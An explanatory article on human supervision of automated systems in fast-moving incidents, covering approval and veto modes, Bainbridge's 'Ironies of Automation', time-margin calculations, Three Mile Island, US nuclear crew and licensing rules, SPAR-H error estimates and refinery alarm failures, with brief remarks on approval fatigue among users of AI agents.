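# Human supervision of automated systems in fast-moving incidents

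## What a human supervisor does and how much time the job allows

A human supervisor is a person who watches a largely automated system as it runs and has the means and authority to step in when it fails. Nuclear reactors, airliners, driverless cars, power grids and trading systems run under this kind of supervision much of the time. More recently, so do AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Supervision is easiest to defend when trouble builds slowly. It is much harder to rely on in a fast incident, a failure that does serious harm within about the time a supervisor needs to notice, understand and act.

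Supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. Someone who runs a pump by hand watches the flow so that she can adjust it. Each adjustment shows her how the plant responds, and after a few hours she has a fair idea of what it will do next. Once a controller makes the adjustments, she watches, sometimes for weeks, for a departure from normal that may never come. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues for choosing carefully which functions to automate because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

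### Approval, interruption and review

A person can supervise an automated system in three ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the person must approve each action, the system waits. If the person watches and can interrupt, the action goes ahead. If the person reviews the record afterwards, the action has already had its effect.

Approval is usually called "human in the loop" and watching "human on the loop". Both terms have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and DiNapoli (2026) cites this definition for military AI in *The End of the Loop*. Usage has since become loose, and *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, warns that many people who use the phrase never define which loop they mean.

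Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a firmer definition based on cause and effect. When a person's approval is required, the process produces no decision without it. When a person has the power to interrupt, the process produces its decision by default, and the person can prevent or change it. Baum and Laux point to two adjacent levels on a widely used scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The move from 5 to 6 is only one step on the scale, but if the supervisor is distracted, the computer does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

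That reversal determines how much speed matters. A slow approver causes delay, which is harmless as long as waiting is harmless. The problem with approval is the number of requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which an AI agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and users' own reports, so it gives no rate at which this happens. Usage data do suggest that people tire of approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported on a study in which the AI company Anthropic examined millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent. Experienced users moved towards automatic approval and interrupted more often when something looked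 unusual. The figures don't show whether their interruptions came in time.

Reviewing a decision after it has taken effect comes too late to help that case, but it can change how the system behaves next time, through new settings or retraining. Baum and Laux point out that if an organisation holds a batch of decisions back until someone has checked them, the checker can still stop each one, even days later, because none has taken effect yet.

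One person may supervise in several ways at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver confirms each lane change and can override the car's choice of route. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for the driver to intervene, though she may be able to set the braking sensitivity beforehand. For the fastest failures, people may be able to contribute only by setting limits in advance.

### Bainbridge's argument

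*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why monitoring an automated system is hard. It covers mainly process industries such as chemical production, with some examples from the flight deck.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes how a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do them. They also tend to be hard, because the easy parts of the job were automated first.

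The same change removes the practice that supervisors need for hard tasks. People can quickly recall how a plant behaves only if they use that knowledge often, and they develop it only by acting on it and seeing the result. They forget classroom teaching that isn't accompanied by exercises, and their manual skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have that experience.

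A supervisor also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who steps in when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time, so if she must act quickly, she has to do so with minimal information.

Supervisors struggle to stay attentive to a display where almost nothing happens. They also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster than a person and take more into account. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to run the process, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also noticed that a good automatic controller can hide a fault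 by compensating for the drift. The readings stay normal, and by the time a trend appears, the process may be past control.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, because their supervisors learn almost nothing on the job.

Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and some of the studies she cited complicate her argument. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. Automation can therefore give a supervisor time, as long as it keeps working. Her argument applies most strongly when the automation itself has failed. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents,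 arguing that people who hand over more of their work get less practice in the judgement needed to check the agent. They describe the evidence for this as still emerging.

### The time test

Whether a supervisor can prevent a particular harm comes down to two lengths of time. Time available runs from the first usable sign of a failure to the point after which intervention no longer prevents the harm. Time required is the time the supervisor needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to work. Intervention works only if:

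**noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting + time to take effect < time available**

In an invented example, a valve that feeds a storage tank sticks open, and the tank will overflow 12 minutes later. The level alarm sounds at minute 5, which leaves 7 minutes. The supervisor takes 1 minute to notice the alarm and 3 minutes to establish that the valve is stuck and the level gauge is working. She takes 1 minute to decide to close a second valve further up the pipe and send the command, and that valve takes 1 minute to shut. These steps take 6 minutes in total, so the flow stops at minute 11, 1 minute before the tank would overflow.

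If the diagnosis takes 5 minutes, perhaps because two gauges give different readings, the total rises to 8 minutes. The supervisor still diagnoses the problem correctly and takes the right action, but the second valve shuts at minute 13, a minute after the tank has overflowed.

The owner can fix this by setting the alarm lower in the tank, so that it sounds at minute 3, or by adding a switch that shuts the second valve automatically when the level reaches a higher mark, say at minute 9.

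| Invented case | First sign | Time available | Time required | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, 3-minute diagnosis | minute 5 | 7 min | 6 min | 1 min |
| Supervisor, 5-minute diagnosis | minute 5 | 7 min | 8 min | −1 min |
| 5-minute diagnosis, earlier alarm | minute 3 | 9 min | 8 min | 1 min |
| Automatic valve, no supervisor | minute 9 | 3 min | 1 min | 2 min |

The earlier alarm will also sound for harmless rises in level, and too many alarms make the important one easy to miss. The automatic valve starts later than any supervisor but finishes sooner, because it acts without a diagnosis.

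Nuclear regulators make this calculation formally, but they don't all count from the same moment. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), counts from when the operator receives an indication that the plant needs protection. The association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that started the trouble. For the tank, that event comes 5 minutes before the supervisor could know anything about it.

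They also differ on when the time available ends. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), counts time until the adverse consequences occur. ONR counts only until the safety equipment must start to work. Under ONR's method, the tank supervisor must finish by minute 11, because the valve needs the final minute to move. She finishes at minute 10, so the margin is again 1 minute. Either method is sound as long as the analyst counts the valve's travel time exactly once.

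A calculated margin of 1 minute is thin. The NRC guidance, which covers work that plant staff do outside the control room during a fire, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. The NRC wants the estimate to include extra time for problems that a drill leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, a radio that does not work, or an operator who is on the far side of the plant. Any one of these could use up the tank's spare minute. ONR likewise advises analysts to test whether a small delay causes a sudden large change in the outcome, which it calls a cliff edge. It adds that time is never the only influence on how people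 perform, and may not be the main one.

Bainbridge had already sorted remedies by how quickly a process fails. If it can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. If it fails within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures between these speeds, operators can gain time by practising responses on a realistic simulator until they can perform them without thinking. If even a practised operator cannot complete all the necessary steps in time, the equipment must perform some of them.

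Another option is to slow the machine to a pace that a person can follow. Bainbridge noted that this might mean giving up the most efficient method. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same dilemma for autonomous systems that run faster than human reactions, where reducing their speed or scope makes them easier to supervise but less valuable.

### What a stop control leads to

A stop control lets a supervisor halt a system or remove its power to act. Its value depends on whether the system can reach a safe state. This is a condition in which people can leave the system without further harm, as with a shut-down reactor or a parked car.

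ONR generally does not want a plant to depend on quick human action, but its guide accepts that a crane driver at a nuclear site might be an exception. The driver is already in control of the load, and only a few things can go wrong, all of them easy to see. The driver has very little to diagnose because the right response to every fault is to stop the crane.

Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as her example of a process that people must stabilise because they cannot simply shut it down. Whoever takes over has to keep flying while working out what is wrong, and the safe state, a runway, may be an hour away. Even in the tank example, closing the second valve protects the tank but moves the overflow elsewhere if the plant upstream cannot hold the liquid. The supervisor needs to know whether it can before she presses the button, and if she has to find out during the incident, she will need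 more time.

### Whether the safety case counts on a person

Automatic protection is equipment that detects a dangerous condition and acts without waiting for a person. It is separate from the automation that runs the process day to day. ONR compares it to the net under a tightrope walker, which can be removed without affecting the walk. ONR describes a typical layout in which a "High" alarm indicates that a reading is drifting but still within normal limits, and the operator corrects it. A "High High" alarm indicates that the reading has left those limits, and a safety system acts by itself. ONR expects operators to be able to start a safety system early, but not to be able to switch it off while the condition that triggered it persists.

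A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run. A credited human action is an intervention that the safety case relies on to prevent or limit an accident. For each fault, the people who write the case have to decide whether to claim such an action, because the choice affects the design. If they claim one, they need evidence that the person will be present, trained and quick enough. If they don't, the equipment has to be adequate on its own, and any help from the supervisor is extra. ONR's position is that if a plant's owner cannot support a claim about its operators with evidence, it should change the design, the way the plant runs, or the claim.

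For reactors, ONR expects the design to need no human intervention for approximately 30 minutes. ONR explains this figure as a design principle, and it was not derived from measurements of operators. The reasoning is that mistakes are most likely just after an event begins, when the operator faces many alarms, is under stress and does not yet understand the situation. According to an early NRC document, a working group of the American Nuclear Society drew up interim response times while acknowledging that it lacked adequate data, because designers needed some basis for choosing between operator and automatic action. The society's standard still serves that purpose. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec describes its scope as the time requirements that an operator action must meet to receive credit in a safety analysis. Under the 30-minute rule, the invented tank, which allows 7 minutes, would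 get an automatic valve however skilled the supervisor was.

The worst approach is to rely on a person without admitting it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they assume people will catch its errors. It gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, the providers assumed that oncologists would spot bad recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge them. In nuclear terms, the providers credited a human action without checking that it was feasible.

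### Number of staff, competence, authority and time

Four things are worth checking in any supervised system: how many people are watching, what they are able to do, what they are allowed to do without asking, and how much time they have to act.

A staffing count should include only people who are free to act. The NRC requires the number of people available for post-fire actions to match the analysis and to exclude the fire brigade, whose members will be busy with the fire. The same reasoning applies to the supervision ratio, the number of systems that one supervisor watches at a time. One person may easily manage twenty systems that are running normally but be unable to handle two that fail at the same time.

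A competent supervisor knows the system and has recently practised handling its failures. The NRC asks for written procedures, training on them and periodic demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as they safely can. Bainbridge argued that training in set procedures is not enough, because no set of procedures covers every fault. She thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in the plant.

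Supervisors may have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had the formal power to override it. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, and that advisers had too much work and too little training. An employer's targets can also undermine this authority. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed welfare overpayments, staff passed automated debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes motivation among the conditions for an effective overseer, along with the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, and self-control, which fatigue can remove. In both the Polish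 and Australian cases, people had days or weeks to object and mostly did not, so there is little reason to expect better from someone who has only minutes in a fast-moving incident.

Of the four things a supervisor needs, time is the only one that goodwill cannot increase, and shortfalls in the other three use it up. A supervisor with too many screens notices a fault later, and one who has never seen the fault before takes longer to diagnose it. If the tank supervisor has to telephone a manager for permission to close the valve and the call takes more than a minute, it will be too late to save the tank.

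## Nuclear control rooms and their licensed crews

US law sets how many people must watch a running nuclear reactor, how they qualify and how long they may work. The staffing rule resulted from an accident in which the crew had more than an hour and a half to stop a leak they did not know about.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators could then no longer remove enough heat from the water that cooled the reactor, so that water grew hotter and its pressure rose. After about 3 seconds a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and after about 8 seconds the reactor shut itself down. The pressure then fell, and at about 13 seconds the control system cut the power that held the relief valve open. This should have closed the valve, but it stuck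 open and cooling water drained out through it.

The lamp for that valve went out on the control panel. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the lamp showed only whether the valve had power. Two operators were at the panel, the shift supervisor was close by, and the shift foreman soon joined them. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes. There was also a second fault: two closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators. An operator found and opened them about 8 minutes into the accident.

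At about 2 minutes, automatic protection had started to pump extra water into the reactor, which was the right response to a leak. But the crew was watching the water level rise in the pressuriser, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the cooling water under pressure. They had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill up, because without its cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control. A high level also normally meant that the whole system had plenty of water, but this did not hold with a valve stuck open at the top of the tank. No gauge showed the level in the reactor itself. At about 4½ minutes, the crew stopped one injection pump and cut back the flow from the other.

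By 73 minutes the main coolant pumps were shaking because they were moving a mixture of steam and water, and the crew began to turn them off. The last two stopped at about 100 minutes. The water then fell below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated. At 2 hours 22 minutes, after a supervisor from the next shift came in and looked at the readings afresh, the crew closed a second valve in the same pipe and the leak stopped. About half the core melted in the accident.

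Closing that valve took only a moment, so the crew needed nearly all of the time for diagnosis. They had far more time available than the supervisor of the hypothetical tank. Three Mile Island was therefore not a fast incident, and faster operators would not have prevented it. The automatic protection worked, but the crew turned it down while the low pressure that had triggered it persisted, an intervention that ONR expects designs to prevent.

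Before the accident, US rules required one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). After several studies by its own staff, the industry and others, the NRC published a stricter rule on 11 July 1983 that sets a minimum number of operators and senior operators for every shift. For a single running reactor, the rule requires two operators and two senior operators. Unit 2 already had that many on duty on the night of the accident, but they did not understand the situation well enough. A 1985 policy statement addressed that problem more directly by calling for engineering expertise on each shift, which a plant can provide through a separate shift technical advisor or a senior operator who also fills that role.

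### The minimum crew

A licensed operator may handle the controls of a reactor, and a licensed senior operator may also direct other operators. Section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the minimum number of each, and the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator* (NUREG-1791, 2005) reproduces these minimums. A reactor counts as running unless it is in cold shutdown or refuelling.

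| Reactors on site | Running | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The 2005 guidance attributes these figures to a "margin of safety" policy of having enough people to run the plant, plus one more in case something happens to one of them. The rule also says that while workers load or move fuel in the core, a senior operator must supervise them directly and have no other duties, so that the operator's attention is not divided.

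These numbers apply to the whole site, and fewer people have to be in the control room. While a reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed operator or senior operator must be at the controls. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) lists seven occasions between 1992 and 1994 on which plants broke these rules. The shortest lapse, at the H. B. Robinson plant, lasted 5 to 10 seconds. The longest was at Byron, where a two-reactor control room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes while one reactor ran at full power. The operators noticed the senior operator's absence only when a colleague telephoned to speak to him. At Hope Creek, two senior operators left by different doors, each believing that the other had taken charge.

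Nobody at Hope Creek decided to leave the control room unsupervised. The handover was informal and each man's assumption was reasonable. Plants responded with training and discipline, and some put clips or bands on security cards to remind the holder not to walk out. The NRC took enforcement action in some cases, against individual operators as well as companies. Even an absence of seconds is treated as a reportable failure, because a rule that someone must always be present has no natural point at which a short absence becomes acceptable.

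### Getting and keeping a licence

The licensing rules are in *Part 55* of the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations. The company that runs the plant must put each candidate forward and certify that it has trained her and needs her.

An applicant for an operator's license must, as part of her training, perform at least five significant manipulations of the controls that change the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction. She can perform them on the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room and models its most recent load of fuel. A physician also examines her, and the company that runs the plant certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that her health will not impair her work.

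The written examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. Candidates for a senior licence are also tested on seven more, including how to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure. The company may write, run and mark the examination, but the NRC must approve it before candidates take it.

An operating test follows, with one part done on a walk through the plant and another usually done on the simulator. It draws on 13 abilities, including recognising and responding to alarms, interpreting instruments, running the emergency cooling systems and working as a member of the control room team. A candidate who fails can apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

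The licence covers one plant and lasts six years, or until the holder leaves the company. Unlike a truck driver, an operator therefore cannot take the licence to another employer. The NRC can waive the examinations for an applicant with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but the applicant must still have learned the new plant's procedures.

To keep their licences, holders must complete a requalification programme at least every two years, which includes a comprehensive written examination, and take an operating test every year. Unless the NRC has approved a different programme, the company must have its crews practise a list of 27 operations and faults. Crews practise twelve of these every year, including leaks of cooling water, loss of feedwater and loss of electrical power. The entry on leaks includes the behaviour of a pressurised reactor whose cooling water has reached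 boiling point, which is the condition the crew at Three Mile Island did not recognise. Most of this training happens on simulators and gives supervisors the practice that Bainbridge said the job no longer provides.

To stay active, operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Even quiet shifts keep them familiar with how the plant looks when nothing is wrong, which they need to notice a fault early. Operators who fall short must work at least 40 hours under another licensed operator before returning to duty, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. Operators also have a medical examination every two years and take part in drug and alcohol testing.

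Part 26 of the same regulations limits working hours. An operator may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. She must normally have 10 hours off between shifts and an unbroken 34 hours off in any nine days. Companies must also either give a minimum number of days off or hold average hours to 54 a week over a period of up to six weeks. They can waive the limits only to prevent or deal with a problem that affects safety or security, and only after a supervisor has assessed the person face to face. The breaks and the weekly average do more to prevent fatigue than the daily cap, which still allows a shift long enough to leave an operator poorly fit to diagnose a leak.

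### Whether the design may count on the crew

Designers still cannot assume that a licensed crew can perform any task at any speed. The 2005 NRC guidance calls for a task analysis covering the timing and workload of each crew task, and whether two tasks would need the same person at once.

The American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, limits how soon a safety analysis may assume the crew has acted. It sets minimum times, with one allowance for diagnosis and another for carrying out the steps. These times are longer for rarer and more serious accidents, and for work outside the control room. If the accident leaves less time than the standard requires, the analysis may not take credit for the action, however quickly the crew performs it in training.

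In Germany, automatic protection had to do everything necessary for the first 30 minutes of any accident that a plant was designed to withstand, and the analysis could count on the crew only after that. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, but ONR's figure of about 30 minutes follows the same principle. A fixed period is crude, since some actions are obvious within two minutes and others are still unclear after an hour. Its advantage is that designers under pressure to save money on equipment cannot shorten it by making optimistic estimates of how fast people think. A fixed period would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where the equipment needed no intervention in the first half hour but the crew interfered with it.

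A designer may claim an action that passes the time rule, but the evidence that a crew can perform it comes from simulators. Analysts test people under the conditions that would strain the crew most and check whether they meet set targets. The guidance calls this validation the most important step in judging a proposed crew. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* stresses that validation, which tests the design, is separate from operator examinations, which test the person, even if both use a simulator. For a new plant, validation has to happen before there are any licensed operators, so trained instructors or staff with a vendor's certificate may take their place.

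Validation in a simulator has two weaknesses that better software cannot remove. The crew being tested knows that something is about to go wrong, probably within the hour, whereas a crew in a real plant may have watched steady operation for months. The test also cannot include a fault that nobody has imagined, so a crew's good handling of twenty foreseen faults is only indirect evidence of how it would handle an unforeseen one.

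### Time and the estimated chance of error

Risk analysts commonly use SPAR-H to estimate how often people will fail at a task. The Idaho National Laboratory developed the method for the NRC, which published it in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6883. It starts with a basic error rate of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action such as closing a valve. The analyst then applies a multiplier to each rate for each of eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the quality of the displays, fitness for duty and the way the organisation works. The multiplier is 1 when a factor is at its normal level.

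Available time has the widest range of effects on diagnosis. If the crew has about two-thirds of the time an average crew needs, the analyst classes the time as barely adequate and multiplies the rate by 10. If the crew has more than twice the time needed, and more than 30 minutes, the multiplier is 0.01. If it has less time than the task can possibly take, failure is certain and the analyst enters a probability of 1.

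An average crew needs 20 minutes to diagnose a hypothetical leak. Everything is normal except the time available for diagnosis. Once the crew understands the leak, closing the valve is an ordinary action, and they have enough time to do it.

| Time for diagnosis | Diagnosis error | Action error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes (barely adequate) | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 20 minutes (normal) | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
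| 60 minutes (ample) | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |

The crew fails about one time in 10 when it has 13 minutes, and about one time in 900 when it has an hour. The extra time makes misdiagnosis a thousand times less likely, but failure overall only about 90 times less likely, because with an hour available the most likely error is turning the wrong switch. Having more than an hour to think would barely help, but a better-labelled panel might.

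Real accidents also bring stress and complexity. Suppose stress is high and the leak is moderately complex, each of which doubles the rate for diagnosis. With ample time the estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004. With barely adequate time, three factors are now worse than normal. Multiplying everything could then give a probability above 1, so the method switches to a correction:

**error = (base rate × combined multiplier) ÷ (base rate × (combined multiplier − 1) + 1)**

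The combined multiplier is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, so the hurried crew's probability of misdiagnosing the leak would be 0.4 ÷ 1.39, or about 0.29.

These multipliers are rounded judgements that nobody has measured one by one on working crews, and the method lets extra time make up for almost any other defect. A misleading display carries a multiplier of 50. With ample time, the estimated chance of a failed diagnosis is still only 0.01 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is lower than for a normal crew with good displays and ordinary time. The crew at Three Mile Island had a long time to think about a misleading lamp, but mostly went on believing it. SPAR-H is therefore more convincing as evidence that 13 minutes is too little time than that 60 minutes is plenty.

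### The case for smaller crews

A plant may not need the crew that section 50.54(m) prescribes if its operators have hours to respond and very little to do. The NRC guidance of 2005 made this argument early. Many newer designs cool themselves by gravity and natural circulation, with few pumps or valves that have to work. This gives operators more time, including time to call in more staff. Automation can bring the reactor to a safe shutdown by itself, and better displays let one person monitor more equipment. The staffing table in section 50.54(m) also doesn't cover some new plants, because it assumes at most three reactors on a site and two per control room.

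NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, tested this argument. It planned to run up to 12 reactor modules from one control room, at first with six licensed operators. It later proposed cutting the crew to three and dropping the separate shift technical advisor, and the NRC accepted the plan in 2021. The table requires five licensed people for two large reactors in one control room, or 0.4 reactors per person. NuScale's plan has four modules per person, ten times as many, though each module is far smaller than a conventional reactor.

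The NRC guidance of 2026 explains why the staff agreed to do without the advisor. They reviewed a validation test of the control room crew and an analysis of the operators' tasks. They also relied on the design of the displays, the training programme and the presence of a second senior operator to help the one in charge. Finally, they considered that the plant depends less on operator action and that the crew would have ample time to ask for outside help before any safety function was in danger.

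Much of the case rests on those last two reasons, which come from the same analysis that found the plant safe. If that analysis missed a fault, the plant would have the fewest people for the situation in which it needed them most. The traditional crew, with its one spare person, was a hedge against such mistakes. Supporters of smaller crews can reply that at Three Mile Island, the operators overrode equipment that was responding correctly. A larger crew therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, and a plant that people cannot easily disrupt may be worth more than an extra operator.

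The 2005 guidance lists concerns that apply even if the design analysis is sound. Operators with a less active role may become less aware of the plant's state. They have to keep track of several reactors and may have to manage different operations on them at once. A small crew is also harder to schedule without causing fatigue. An earthquake or the loss of the power grid would affect all 12 of NuScale's modules together. The extra time the design allows is meant to cover that case, provided that help can reach the site.

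Neither side has much operating experience to draw on, and the evidence comes from simulators and analysis. It supports a smaller crew for a particular plant that has passed a hard test, but not a general rule that automation reduces the number of people required. The 2026 guidance warns that the old table could prescribe too few operators for a new design as well as too many.

Under the older rules, a company that wants a smaller crew can generally request an exemption only after it has its operating licence, according to the NRC, although it can submit the supporting evidence earlier. By the time it can make the request, it has already designed and built a control room for the crew it hopes to have.

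### Part 53 and two kinds of plant

A new set of rules, Part 53, removes the need for an exemption. The NRC affirmed it on 25 March 2026 as a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing routes (Campbell, 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*), and it took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

Part 53, which has no table of crew sizes, first classifies a plant by whether it needs human action to limit an accident. A plant that does is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facility, and one whose equipment and physics can limit the accident unaided is a "self-reliant-mitigation" facility. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* sets out the duties that follow. Every applicant must state how it divides the safety functions among people, automation, powered safety equipment, passive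 features and the reactor's own physical behaviour, and so declare its credited human actions.

If a plant needs human action, the company that runs it proposes how many operators and senior operators it will have and supports those numbers with human factors analysis. The operators hold individual licences, much as under Part 55. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the NRC approves the staffing plan along with the plant's licence, and the company must then follow the plan.

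A plant that does not need human action can use generally licensed operators. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not license each person individually. The company trains and examines its operators under NRC-approved programmes. There must be enough operators to monitor every fuelled reactor continually, with somebody responsible at all times. They must be able to receive plant data, send staff to the reactor promptly and carry out their part of the emergency plan.

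Both kinds of plant must let licensed operators start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location". The rule keeps a stop control even where the safety case does not rely on anyone using it, and the control does not have to be in a traditional control room. For plants that do need human action, the NRC's 2026 guidance already instructs reviewers to look for monitoring with portable devices, including off site, and for control of several sites from one room. A remote shutdown command depends on the communications link, so the time required includes any delay in that link.

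Engineering advice may also come remotely. Part 53 requires that operators can reach someone who knows the plant and has an engineering or science degree or a professional engineer's licence. The reviewer asks how long that help takes, counting until an on-site engineer reaches the operators or a remote one answers the request. The measure for remote engineers is lenient, because an engineer who has just answered the telephone does not yet know what the plant is doing.

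Under Part 53, a senior operator or a generally licensed operator can approve an emergency step that departs from the plant's licence, without calling a manager, if it is needed immediately to protect the public and no permitted step would be adequate. In routine operation, however, a reactor may adjust its output to follow grid demand as long as either an operator or an automatic system can immediately refuse a dangerous request.

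### Proposals still open in October 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a much larger revision of its licensing rules. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists the parts to be amended. The list omits Parts 26 and 55, so the rules on working hours and operator licences would stay the same. It includes Part 50, which contains the crew table, but none of the 17 main provisions summarised in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) changes crew sizes. Those provisions cover matters such as construction, siting and quality assurance. The table could still be revised, since *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, September 2026) describes a broad proposal that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

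Part 57, which the NRC proposed on 1 May, goes further on supervision. It covers microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts, and other reactors of similar risk. To qualify, a design must limit the dose at the site boundary during an accident to 1 rem (10 millisieverts) and hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

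Neither proposal was final by early October. That month the NRC completed a narrower rule, which ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes as the first major reactor rule finalised under the 2025 executive order that prompted both proposals. The order requires a final Part 57 by 23 November 2026, according to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The NRC's chairman told POWER that he was aiming for a commission review of the July package around the end of the year or early in 2027.

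According to the NRC's own summary, *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Staffing and qualification rules would reflect the smaller role of operators. Where operator action is not critical to safety, a company could also propose its own fitness-for-duty programme. This is consistent with the rest of the scheme, because a supervisor's fatigue matters less if the safety case does not depend on her actions. It also means that there could be the least outside assurance of fitness for duty for the supervisors with the smallest role. The NRC specifically asked for public comment on remote and autonomous operation, and the comment period closed on 15 June.

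## Chemical plants and pipelines, where alarms call the operator

The operator of a chemical plant or a pipeline usually learns of a fault from an alarm. The safety case may assume that she responds well before the half-hour that nuclear designers allow, so she has to work out quickly what the alarm means and what to do about it. In the two accidents below, the alarms worked and the operators saw them. Operators at a Welsh refinery had too many alarms to follow, while staff at a pipeline in Michigan had only a few but explained them away.

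### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators had received hundreds of alarms in the last minutes before the explosion. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated, and its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the main failings. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. The screens gave no overview of the process, though one might have helped the operators see that liquid was building up. The operators responded less effectively because there were so many alarms, and they tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

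The liquid ended up in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A drum in that system catches liquid before the gas reaches the flare. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concluded that such drums need a critical high-level alarm that promptly starts pumping the liquid out, fast enough to keep it from overflowing into the flare pipework.

As at Three Mile Island, the control room had a false indication of a valve's position. But the operators of a refinery unit can usually reach a safe state by shutting it down. Shutting down stops production, so people who think they are about to fix a problem have a reason to carry on a little longer. Better alarms would not have repaired the valve, and HSE also blamed poor maintenance and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed.

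### How engineers design an alarm system

Two documents guide most of this work. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), better known as EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide by a British association of equipment users. ISA-18.2 is an American standard. IChemE draws on both to define an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that requires no action belongs in a log.

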